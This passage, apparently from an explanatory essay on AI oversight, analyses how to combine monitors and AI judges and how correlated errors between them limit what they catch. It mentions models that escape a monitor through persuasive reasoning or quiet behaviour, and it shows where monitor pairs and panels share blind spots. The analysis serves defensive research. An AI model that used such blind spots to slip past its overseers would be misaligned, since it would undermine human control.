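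A developer who trusts its own estimate of the risks might face a regulator who doesn't. On the original table, a strict shortlist contains only blocking everything, so the developer's estimate can't affect the choice. Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist of every contract whose guarantee is close enough to the best one. If the regulator accepts a highest risk of 60 instead of 50, the developer with the 80, 10 and 10 per cent prior can use the action-and-reasoning monitor, and its average loss falls from 50 to 19. A limit of 55 would allow an equal mixture of that monitor and blocking, with an average loss of 34.5. The two sides need to agree on how much worst-case protection to give up, but they can keep different priors.

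### Running two methods together

The overseer may be able to reduce the tradeoff before choosing. One way is to run the action monitor and the action-and-reasoning monitor side by side and block whatever either one flags. The action monitor isn't shown the reasoning, so a model can't use persuasive reasoning to avoid being flagged by it. The other monitor still catches what a transparent model reveals in its reasoning. At best, the pair has risks of 10, 30 and 60, which dominates debate and either monitor alone.

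This requires the second monitor to add no computing or false alarms. Suppose instead that these raise the pair's risk by 3 on every model, to 13, 33 and 63. The pair then no longer dominates either monitor, since each has a risk of 60 on the quiet model and the pair has 63. The pair may still be the better choice. Its average loss is lower than the action monitor's if the transparent model's probability is above 15 per cent, and lower than the action-and-reasoning monitor's if the persuasive model's probability is above 15 per cent. It is at most 3 points worse than either monitor on any model, a much smaller tradeoff than the 20 points between the two original monitors.

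The overseer can limit false alarms by setting each monitor to flag fewer cases. Suppose two monitors each catch 70 per cent of bad cases at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 60 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. If the overseer runs both at the 1 per cent setting and acts on either flag, the combined false alarm rate can't exceed 2 per cent. If the monitors miss cases independently, both miss 0.4 · 0.4 = 16 per cent of bad cases, so together they catch 84 per cent. Running costs aside, the combination dominates either monitor alone at its 2 per cent setting.

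Shared blind spots reduce the gain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The probability that both monitors miss is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Their combined catch rate is 84 per cent with no correlation and falls to the single monitor's 70 per cent when ρ is about 0.58. With perfectly correlated errors, the second monitor never catches anything the first one misses.

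### Correlated errors in AI judges

Recent measurements put the correlation close to that level for some of the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the misses of the two monitors in the example were as strongly correlated, the pair would catch 70.6 per cent of bad cases, barely more than one monitor alone. However, the judges in the study were comparing answers, not looking for misbehaviour.

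Larger panels don't solve the problem. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as n correlated ones is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions the majority was right 77.7 per cent of the time and the best single judge 84.2 per cent. An overseer who could identify that judge in advance would do better without the other eight, at a ninth of the number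 of calls.

Errors that a judge shares with the model it judges matter at least as much for oversight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. A judge that shares a mistake marks it as correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour similar models even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice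 form.

Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one therefore tends to reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for another strong model to catch.

Choosing a judge from a different developer helped little in two studies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same factual claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the share rose slightly. Under the formula, accuracy can matter as much as diversity. If both checkers have an error rate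 of 20 per cent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate of shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Lowering one checker's error rate to 15 per cent instead cuts it slightly more.

Judges that differ in ability seem to make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five of the smaller judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent. More independent evidence is useful only if the overseer can combine it without letting the weaker judges outvote the stronger ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors, so passing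 cases from one type to the other brought only small gains.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two checkers pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, both checkers accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true one. Those 6 contradictions prove that both checkers are wrong about the same claim in at least 6 per cent of pairs. In the other 4 cases, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the overseer can't distinguish this from both being right. Checkers trained to answer consistently make most of their shared errors this way, so a low count of contradictions is weak evidence that two checkers make different errors.
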